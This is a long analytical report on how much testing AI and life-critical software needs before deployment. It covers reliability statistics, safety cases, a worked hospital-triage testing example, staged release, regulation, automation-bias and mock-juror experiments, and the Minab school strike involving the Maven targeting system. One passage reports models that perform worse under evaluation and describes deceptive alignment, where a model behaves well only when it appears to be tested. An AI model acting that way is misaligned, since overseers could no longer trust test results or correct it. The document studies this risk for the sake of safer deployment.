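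Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before putting cars on sale. The largest body of evidence has come from cars already in service. By June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The simple formula doesn't apply because the cars had some failures over those miles. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with the roughly 58 it would expect from human drivers on the same streets. Its comparison adjusts for which parts of each city the cars use and leaves out freeway driving by humans. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering some 50 million of the earlier miles, also found a large gap. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis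 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

### Failure rates too low for any test

Some software has to be far more reliable than a human driver. Critical systems on airliners, for example, are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

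Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by running the software and waiting for it to fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed to fail on average once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every ten billion hours. A tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies running side by side would still expect to wait 114 years. That one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

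Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first see a billion. A tester who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs an even chance of a million must have believed before the test that the program had roughly that chance.

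Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because testing tends to reveal the common faults first. In one set of data from a military command system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each showed up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A developer's good record is also weak support. If a team has met an extremely demanding target on all ten of its previous products, and the tester knows nothing else, the chance that its next product will meet the target is 11 in 12.

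Butler and Finelli allow one exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly, which are much easier to test. In their example, a system that handles one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to test each one would take about 16 months to check to the airliner standard, while a flight-control system would take over a million years. Hospital triage software is more like the first system, since a computer can run through a year of old records far faster than the patients arrived. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right. For triage, this means reading what happened to the patient, which is most of the work in each test case.

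### What a safety case adds

When testing can't demonstrate the required rate, the rest of the support has to come from argument, which organisations set out in a safety case with evidence for each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases to developers of the most capable AI models and notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and treats its mileage figures as a later check.

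For the triage system, the top claim might be that the software is safe for adults who walk in, provided that a nurse sees everyone it tells to wait. The supporting claims might be that the software rarely underrates heart attacks, that nurses catch most of the cases it does underrate, and that staff can switch it off within minutes. The first of these needs test results, the second an observation of nurses at work, and the third a rehearsal. Writing the argument down shows which claims have no evidence behind them. It also lets the hospital rely on several modest safeguards at once, which are much easier to test than a single near-perfect one. If the software misses one patient in 1,000 and nurses independently catch nine misses in ten, the combined rate is one in 10,000. The true rate may be higher, because a patient whose symptoms mislead the software may mislead the nurse as well. Littlewood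 and Strigini report this effect in software, where versions of the same program written by separate teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Readers of a well-written argument can also overlook that nobody ran a test that could have been run. Ashmore (2014), writing from the British defence research laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability helps to show that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", the duty that includes the gross disproportion test. Ashmore accepts that measurement is often impractical, but where it is practical, an organisation that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. This applies to the hospital, because it is practical for it to measure any reasonably common fault.

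### How many cases should the hospital test?

The figures in this example are invented. The hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that the triage software is bad on local patients, meaning that it wrongly tells one seriously ill person to wait for every 500 patients it assesses. If the software is good, it makes this error once in every 100,000 patients. The emergency department sees 20,000 patients a year. Each of these errors costs $2 million, counting the harm to the patient, and checking one old record costs $50.

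A bad system would cause 40 serious misses in its first year, a loss of $80 million. Since the chance of a bad system is 10%, the expected loss is $8 million. A good system would cause about one miss in five years.

The hospital cannot realistically prove that the software is good, because by the rule of three that would take 300,000 cases without a failure, or 15 years of patients. Detecting a bad system takes far fewer cases. A test of n cases exposes a bad system with probability 1 − (1 − 1/500)^n, so the expected loss that remains after the test is $8 million × 0.998^n. Each additional case reduces the remaining expected loss by 1/500.

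| Cases tested | Cost | Chance that a bad system passes | Expected loss remaining | Loss that the next case prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100% | $8 million | $16,000 |
| 300 | $15,000 | 55% | $4.4 million | $8,800 |
| 1,500 | $75,000 | 5% | $397,000 | $790 |
| 2,900 | $145,000 | 0.3% | $24,000 | $48 |
| 4,000 | $200,000 | 0.03% | $2,700 | $5 |
| 20,000 | $1 million | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |

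Under a cost-justified standard, the hospital must keep testing as long as the next case, which costs $50 to check, prevents at least $50 of harm. It can stop at about 2,900 cases. If the hospital must continue until the cost is grossly disproportionate, and that means ten times the harm prevented, it must test until a $50 case prevents only $5 of harm, at about 4,000 cases. If it must do whatever is practically possible, it may have to check its whole archive, assumed here to be last year's 20,000 patients, for $1 million.

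A test of 1,500 cases is too small under every one of these standards, even though it has 95% power to expose a bad system and many people would regard it as thorough. The next 1,400 cases cost $70,000 and prevent about $373,000 of expected loss. The two middle standards require surprisingly similar numbers of cases. Every 1,150 extra cases cut the remaining loss tenfold, so a court that set gross disproportion at 100 times would require only another 1,150. In this example, the hospital's estimate of the risk matters more than the choice between those two standards.

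In the table, going from 4,000 cases to 20,000 costs $800,000 and removes less than $3,000 of expected loss, but the table assumes that a fault affects all patients alike. If a tenth of patients are over 80, a random sample of 2,900 contains about 290 of them, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100 for that group. A clean result on the full archive, which contains 2,000 of them, lowers that limit to about 1 in 670. A hospital worried about frail patients would do better to select their records for testing than to test everyone's.

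### The assumptions, and a rarer fault

The main assumption is that a bad result stops the deployment. If managers would go ahead whatever the test shows, the test prevents nothing and its cost-justified length is zero. If they would ignore half of all bad results, that length falls only to about 2,500 cases, but about $4 million of the expected loss remains however much the hospital tests. Such a hospital would gain more by changing who makes the decision than by checking more records.

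The rule "stop at the first miss" also becomes too strict in a long test. A good system has about a 3% chance of at least one miss in 2,900 cases, but 18% in 20,000. Rejecting good software would also mean losing any reduction in waits it would have brought. After one miss, the hospital should therefore investigate and test more, because a bad system would produce about six misses in 2,900 cases and about 40 in the full archive.

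The other assumptions are that reviewers recognise every miss in the old records, that the records resemble future patients, that the software would run for one year without changing, and that rejecting a system leaves patients no worse off than they are now.

The fault rate is the assumption most worth changing. Suppose a bad system misses one patient in 5,000, so that it causes four serious misses a year instead of 40. The first test case then prevents $160 of harm instead of $16,000, because a fault ten times rarer is a tenth as likely to show up in any given case, and finding it prevents a tenth as much harm. Cost-justified testing stops near 5,800 cases, when a bad system would still pass 31% of the time. If testing must continue until a case costs ten times the harm it prevents, it stops near 17,300 cases, when a bad system would pass 3% of the time.

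At a fault rate of one in 10,000, testing even one case is not cost-justified under the lenient test, because it costs $50 and prevents $40 of harm. Yet a bad system would seriously harm two patients a year. Hospitals that buy the same product can solve this problem by sharing results, provided the fault lies in the software and not in local conditions. If 50 hospitals of this size pooled their tests, about 37,000 cases in total would be cost-justified, or about 740 per hospital. A developer that sells to all 50 can also run those tests, and has at least as strong a reason to do so.

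Delay can reduce the amount of testing that is cost-justified. Suppose that good software would also prevent six serious misses that nurses now make each year. Each week of waiting then causes about $208,000 in expected harm, allowing for the 10% chance that the software is bad. If reviewers check 500 records a week, the delay adds about $415 to the cost of testing each case, and cost-justified testing stops near 1,800 cases. The hospital can avoid most of the delay by hiring more reviewers or by checking records while it is still negotiating the contract.

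### Monitoring and staged release

The deployer can reverse its decision, which the analysis so far treats as final. A bad system produces its first serious miss after about 500 patients on average, which takes nine days at 20,000 patients a year. If staff notice the miss at once and switch the software off, a bad system costs $2 million, a fortieth of the loss over a full year.

Monitoring that good would reduce the need for testing but not remove it. Using the untested software on a patient carries $400 of expected harm, because there is a 10% chance that the system is bad, and a bad system misses one patient in 500 at $2 million each. Testing it on an old record costs $50, so learning from records is eight times cheaper than learning from patients. Testing is cost-justified until about 1,040 cases, when the expected harm per new patient has also fallen to $50.

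In practice, staff will not notice every miss at once. A patient whom the software told to wait may go home and return days later, or die elsewhere. If staff take 30 days to recognise the first miss and act on it, the software will sort another 1,640 patients in that time, and a bad system will harm about three more. Staged release reduces this harm. If the software sorts only a tenth of patients at first, a bad system's first miss is still expected after about 500 patients, which now takes three months. But the software will sort only 164 more patients during the 30-day lag, so the expected number of serious misses falls from 4.3 to 1.3.

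Staged release continues the test on live patients, so the same statistics apply to it. If the hospital had done no other testing, 500 patients without a miss would lower the chance that the software is bad from 10% to about 4%, and 1,500 would lower it to about 0.5%. If the hospital uses the software for a tenth of the department's patients, reaching 1,500 takes nine months, and during that time good software helps only a tenth of the people it could help. A hospital might also begin with minor complaints, which seems kinder, but those patients are the least likely to be seriously ill, so even a long run of sprained ankles without a miss is little evidence about how the software handles chest pain.

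RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a similar choice on a national scale. Cars that reach the road before they match the average driver might improve faster and save more lives overall, but one bad crash could bring a backlash that stops the industry. The argument for early release is strongest when the people exposed to the risk would also gain from the improvement. It is weaker for emergency patients, because a patient the system misjudges now gains nothing if it improves months later.

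### When the arithmetic breaks down

The formulas assume that each test case is a fair draw from the cases the system will meet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a December message to an engineers' mailing list, quotes Strigini defending the RAND conclusion as correct. Strigini also said that the conclusion assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

Testing on archived records may give misleading results. If the hospital leaves out records with blank fields, and half of the software's misses happen on those patients, the failure rate in the test is about 1 in 1,000 when the real one is 1 in 500. A bad system then passes 2,900 cases nearly 6% of the time instead of 0.3%. If all of the misses happen on the excluded patients, a bad system passes every time, however many records the hospital reads. Repeated visits by the same patient are not independent cases,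 so 2,900 records from 1,500 people contain less information than 2,900 records from different people would.

Results from one place may not hold in another, which was the problem with a sepsis warning system that many American hospitals bought. The independent study of Waymo covered Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and Austin was the only city where the cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, against 3.25 for human drivers. The two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods, so the later figure doesn't disprove the earlier one, but it suggests that a poor start in a new place need not last.

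An update can also invalidate earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse the new fault could be. Confidence in the repaired program has to come from running it for a long time again. A hospital can retest each new version on the same 2,900 records with little extra work, because most of the work in creating a test case is working out the right answer, and that is already done. It should keep the records from the vendor. A developer that can see the cases may tune the software to them, and a clean result would then show only that the software does well on those cases. The hospital also needs to add recent patients from time to time, or the set will gradually stop resembling the patients it treats.

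General-purpose models may behave differently because they are being tested, a problem that Littlewood and Strigini did not have to consider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. A model that behaved well only when its situation looked like a test would be more dangerous. In the extreme case, called deceptive alignment, a model appears to share its developers' aims during testing and pursues others afterwards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses deceptive alignment as its example of what a safety case for an advanced model must address. If the failure rate in tests differs from the rate in use, running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the test rate but does not remove the difference.

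A narrow triage tool that reads pulse, blood pressure and a complaint code cannot distinguish a test from a real patient, but a chatbot that questions patients may well be able to if the test cases look tidier than real conversations. Silent running partly solves this because the model receives the same inputs it would receive in use. A model that could detect that nobody was acting on its answers might still behave differently, so the hospital should give it no information about which mode it is in.

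A test can mislead even if the model doesn't recognise it. The models that researchers retrained to sound warm made new errors but kept their benchmark scores, presumably because the benchmarks didn't include the kind of conversation in which those errors appeared. A hospital that ran 3,000 benchmark questions on such a model would have learned its failure rate on benchmark questions but could have missed the new errors.

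### Should the law require a trial release?

In the calculations above, the hospital counts all the harm to patients as its own loss and estimates the risk honestly. An organisation that does neither will test less. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) presents an economic model of this problem for companies that develop AI.

The model has one developer, a population of households and two periods. Using the AI may harm people other than the user, and nobody knows in advance how badly. In the first period the developer can sell to everybody or to a limited group. A limited release may reveal how large the harm is, and the developer then either sells to everybody or withdraws the product. The developer weighs the price people will pay against only the harm it suffers itself, so it releases products that society would hold back after counting the harm to every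 household.

In this version, making the developer pay for all the harm it causes solves the problem, unless the law limits what the developer can lose. With limited liability, damages can exceed what the developer can pay, so the developer ignores the worst outcomes. Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining liability with a mandatory trial release comes close to the best result for society if testing is cheap. Under this combination, developers would not need official approval before a full release.

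The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reaches a different answer because it assumes that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. Even unlimited liability no longer works, since a developer who expects little harm also expects to pay little. A tax on expected harm fails too, because the regulator would have to adjust it to each developer's private beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to get a lower rate. The best policy has two stages. The regulator first allows full release if uncertainty is low, or requires a limited trial if it is high. It then approves the product or orders its withdrawal based on the results.

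In the hospital example, optimism about the risk reduces testing. Suppose the hospital will have to pay for every miss, but its managers put the chance of a bad system at 1% when the evidence supports 10%. They would stop testing near 1,700 cases and think they had been careful. A bad system would then pass 3% of the time, ten times as often as after 2,900 cases. A hospital that estimates the risk correctly but expects to pay for only one miss in ten would also stop near 1,700 cases.

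The regulator chooses the size of the trial by the same kind of comparison, weighing what it may learn against the harm to the people in the trial. In this model, an unregulated developer that underestimates the harm to others runs its trial on too many people. More testing is therefore not always more cautious, because a trial on live users exposes each of them to the fault, while testing on any number of records hurts no one.

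Guerreiro and colleagues think practice has moved towards their model. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before a wider release. More than 50 financial regulators also run "sandboxes", in which firms try out new products on a limited number of customers.

The result depends heavily on using the regulator's estimate of the risk to evaluate every outcome. The model also assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If a regulator is too fearful, the same two-stage rule will keep useful software from patients, and this would not appear as a loss in the model. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that powerful companies can capture a regulator, that harm is hard to measure, and that compliance may be costly enough to discourage innovation.

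The model describes developers selling to the public, so it needs some adjustment for deployers. Emergency patients don't choose or pay for the triage software, and most will never know it was used, so they can't put pressure on the hospital by refusing to buy it. An extended version of the model covers customers who overlook the harm a product does to them, and in that version the gap between what the developer wants and what society wants is wider. The case for having someone else decide whether a trial has succeeded is therefore probably stronger for hospitals than for sellers of consumer products. A government regulator could decide, but so could a hospital safety committee that had no part in buying the software. The hospital could also set the number of misses that would end the trial before the trial begins.

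## Controlled experiments: human checks on AI and how people judge care

The safety case for the hospital's triage software assumed that nurses would catch nine of every ten patients whom the software wrongly told to wait. That figure is a guess unless the hospital has measured it. Researchers have measured how well people check AI by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies is called automation bias, and rejecting advice that deserves trust is called algorithm aversion.

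### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of a military aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

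Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. After AI advice, about 25% of people with a moderate background in AI switched, compared with 20% of those who knew least about it and 16% of those who knew most. The "extensive testing" label raised switching after AI advice by a little under two percentage points.

Switching isn't always a mistake, because someone whose first answer was wrong should switch when the advice is right. The task was also very hard for these participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would average 2.5. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who listens to AI than about how well a competent reviewer catches its errors.

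In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

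Both figures leave out some of the harm. The researchers excluded rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, because there was no switch to measure. The final answer in those rounds was just as wrong. The design also couldn't capture people who fail to act because a system raises no alert, which is the usual danger when triage software underrates an illness.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. This conclusion looks unreliable. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start and the cadet had no reason to change anything.

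The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, although it rests on only 20 rounds in which a cadet followed such advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the other participants, and took part three years later. In the researchers' statistical model, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

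The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, but Kahn and colleagues treat the extra switching as well-placed confidence. Claims about testing can change how readily staff accept an AI's output, so a deployer that exaggerates its tests may weaken its own human check.

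Participants in these experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An operator using a system like Lavender, as +972 Magazine described it, starts from the software's answer, which probably makes independent judgment harder. The participants also were not tired, under fire, or working at the pace of targeting in the war against Iran.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

Clinicians know their task much better than the aircraft spotters did, but wrong advice still misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The system's first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

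| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used no real AI system. The researchers supplied the suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The 30% error rate is also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept, but a lower rate might not make reviewers more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore become worse at catching errors as the software improves.

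More recent studies also suggest that less experienced staff can benefit most from AI and be harmed most by it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased, and showing doctors more of its reasoning didn't restore them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

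The most encouraging result comes from the randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, where general cardiologists worked with an AI system called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of these, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% may leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, because it comes from the cardiologists' own reports.

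The cardiologists may have done better than the radiologists partly because the AI's errors were easier to check. In one case AMIE said a heart scan had found a particular abnormality, and a doctor could see that the scan report didn't mention it. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only look again at the same ambiguous image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

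This is a good reason to give reviewers independent information, such as the original records or a second measurement. An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute because, according to the same review, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The evidence for training is weaker. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are also trained to use it, but its own simulated consultations showed signs of over-reliance. These experiments provide even less evidence about time pressure. In the 2022 aircraft survey, people switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden parts of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

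### Testing staff and software together

The safety case's combined rate is one miss in 10,000 patients. That would rise to about one in 1,800 if the nurses caught errors only as often as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, and to about one in 1,250 if they caught them only as often as the inexperienced radiologists. Triage nurses may do better, but the developer's accuracy figures can't show that.

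*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are out of date, but the trial shows that doctors can gain little from using a model that outscores them.

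A hospital therefore needs to test the error rate of its staff and software working together. It could ask some nurses to sort old cases with the software's advice and others to sort the same cases without it, then compare both groups' final decisions with what happened to the patients. Ordinary records would contain too few software errors to show how often nurses catch them, since even the bad system in the earlier example would make only about six errors in 2,900 cases. If the hospital planted 100 wrong recommendations among the cases and nurses caught about half, it would know their catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

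Planted errors would be far more common than real ones, and nurses who expect them may be more alert than on an ordinary night shift. The measured catch rate would therefore probably be too high. An armed force could run a similar test by planting false target nominations.

### What mock jurors count as careless

If a patient sued over an error that both the software and the nurse missed, an American judge would tell the jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and would give them little further guidance. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) ran four online experiments with 323 adults to study how people apply that instruction.

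Participants read short negligence cases with a standard jury instruction. In one, a transport company hadn't bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides, and a man suffered burns in a crash that such trucks would have prevented. Jaeger told some participants that 90% of similar companies would have bought the safer trucks, and others that only 10% would have. Jaeger also varied whether the safer trucks cost an extra $25,000 or $75,000, while the expected harm they would have prevented stayed at $50,000. Under Hand's formula, only the cost should have affected the verdict.

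Whether the precaution was worth its cost made almost no difference to participants' judgments. They found the defendant negligent 66.5% of the time when it was and 63.3% when it wasn't, a gap that was not statistically significant. Across all four experiments, they found negligence 77.3% of the time when 90% of others would have taken the precaution and 50.5% when 10% would have. Custom influenced their judgments but did not determine them, which is roughly how courts treat custom too. In the first experiment, 42% of participants found the defendant negligent even when the precaution was both unusual and too expensive.

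Custom may have distracted people from the costs, so Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), left it out of five further experiments with 1,046 people. This time the balance of costs and benefits affected judgments in four of the five, all except the only one with a company as the defendant. Both of the 2021 experiments that varied the cost also had companies as defendants. A hospital or a bank may therefore find it hard to persuade a jury that another month of testing was too expensive.

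A higher probability of harm made participants judge defendants more harshly in all five experiments, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. In one case, a farmer could have spent $100,000 to remove a 20% chance of a landslide that would destroy a neighbour's $4,000 barn. The expected loss was $800, but 44% of participants thought the farmer was negligent for not spending the money. These judgments are closer to Keating's view than to Hand's, since people objected to the risk itself. But Keating's argument depends on the severity of the harm, which had a separate effect in only one experiment. None of the five cases involved a risk of death, so they are a poor test of how jurors would react to a rare but fatal software error.

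Jaeger also cites experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi in which mock jurors often wanted to punish companies for having explicitly weighed costs against safety. Other research he cites found that mock jurors were more likely to hold defendants liable who had known that the risk was high. A hospital whose records show that it valued each missed patient at $2 million and stopped testing at 2,900 cases could therefore look callous in court, even if it tested more than most.

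Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could change the verdicts. Participants decided alone, after reading a page of facts they had to accept as true. Real jurors deliberate and hear experts disagree about how often the software fails. Jaeger cites a review that found mock jurors reached similar results from written, audio and video materials, so the written format is probably a minor problem. That review doesn't settle how deliberation or disputed error rates would affect a jury.

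### Doctors who overrule the software

Experiments suggest that jurors' judgments may give doctors a reason to follow AI advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give either standard or non-standard treatment. The results suggested that doctors who follow AI advice to depart from standard treatment face less risk of liability than many people assume.

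In a later study, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They blamed the radiologist more if an AI system had found it than if there had been no AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the radiologist and the AI agreed.

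A radiologist who thinks the AI is wrong takes a legal risk by saying so, which could undermine human review. Like automation bias, this risk pushes radiologists to agree with the AI. In a 2026 follow-up study, mock jurors considered a radiologist who dismissed an AI warning and missed a brain bleed. *Medical malpractice and AI* (Radiology Business) reports that 75% faulted the radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% faulted the radiologist who read it twice. A second reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the software. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

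Telling jurors the AI's error rates also helped the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A jury that knows how often the software raises false alarms can see why a careful doctor might dismiss one. This gives a hospital a reason to measure its software's error rate on its own patients and keep the results, even though the records could be used against it. The radiology experiments varied what jurors knew about the AI's accuracy, but not how much testing the hospital had done, so they don't indicate how many cases a jury would expect a hospital to check.

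## Investigations: what deployers had failed to test, monitor or prepare for

Unlike a mock juror, anyone who judges a real failure has to establish the facts first, often from records held by the organisation that made the mistake. Investigators and researchers have done this for failures in a war, on a stock exchange, in a hospital and on a public road. Not all of the systems were AI, but each organisation had skipped a check that an AI deployer could also skip.

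### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had just learned of the war and were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a death toll of 156, including 120 pupils, replacing an earlier figure of 168.

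The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It became a school more than a decade ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The change is visible in satellite images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area shows up on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had its own website, but American databases still listed the site as military.

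The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The people who build target lists never saw the note. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the record.

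By 2026 the armed forces were also using the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. It combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

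#### Two accounts of AI's part

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, was the first detailed account. It cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who thought the base had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can take in far more information than human analysts. A closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, could have prevented the strike.

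This matched earlier press reporting on the official inquiry. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times report of 11 March that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. According to the Times, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

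In September, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) described a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed overreliance on Palantir's Maven system as a failure, alongside bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The site still had its old military label in Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

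These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the wrong label long before the war, and Bloomberg's sources complained that staff trusted Maven to do a check it didn't do, not that it misread anything. In the experiments on automation bias, people followed bad advice from a machine. At Minab, if Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff also took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

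Central Command could have tested that belief in perhaps a few days by loading Maven with the records of 20 sites that analysts knew had changed use and counting how many the system flagged. Torpey reports that after the strike Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these features have already caught some anomalies. So the check was technically possible, and other records also had something wrong in them.

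David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, but an officer who sees a building labelled as a naval base, and nothing to contradict the label, has no reason to refuse the strike. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

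#### The missing checks and their cost

American practice already included steps that should have caught the error. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery or data from a sister agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Albergotti's sources described a further human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command used it. One former senior intelligence official thought skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

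Suppose an analyst needs an hour to compare a recent image of a site with an old one and search for the site's name online. Checking 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or one week for 25 analysts. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $100,000, a small fraction of the price of one Tomahawk missile. The analysts could have done the work before the war, because the buildings were fixed in place and the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack.

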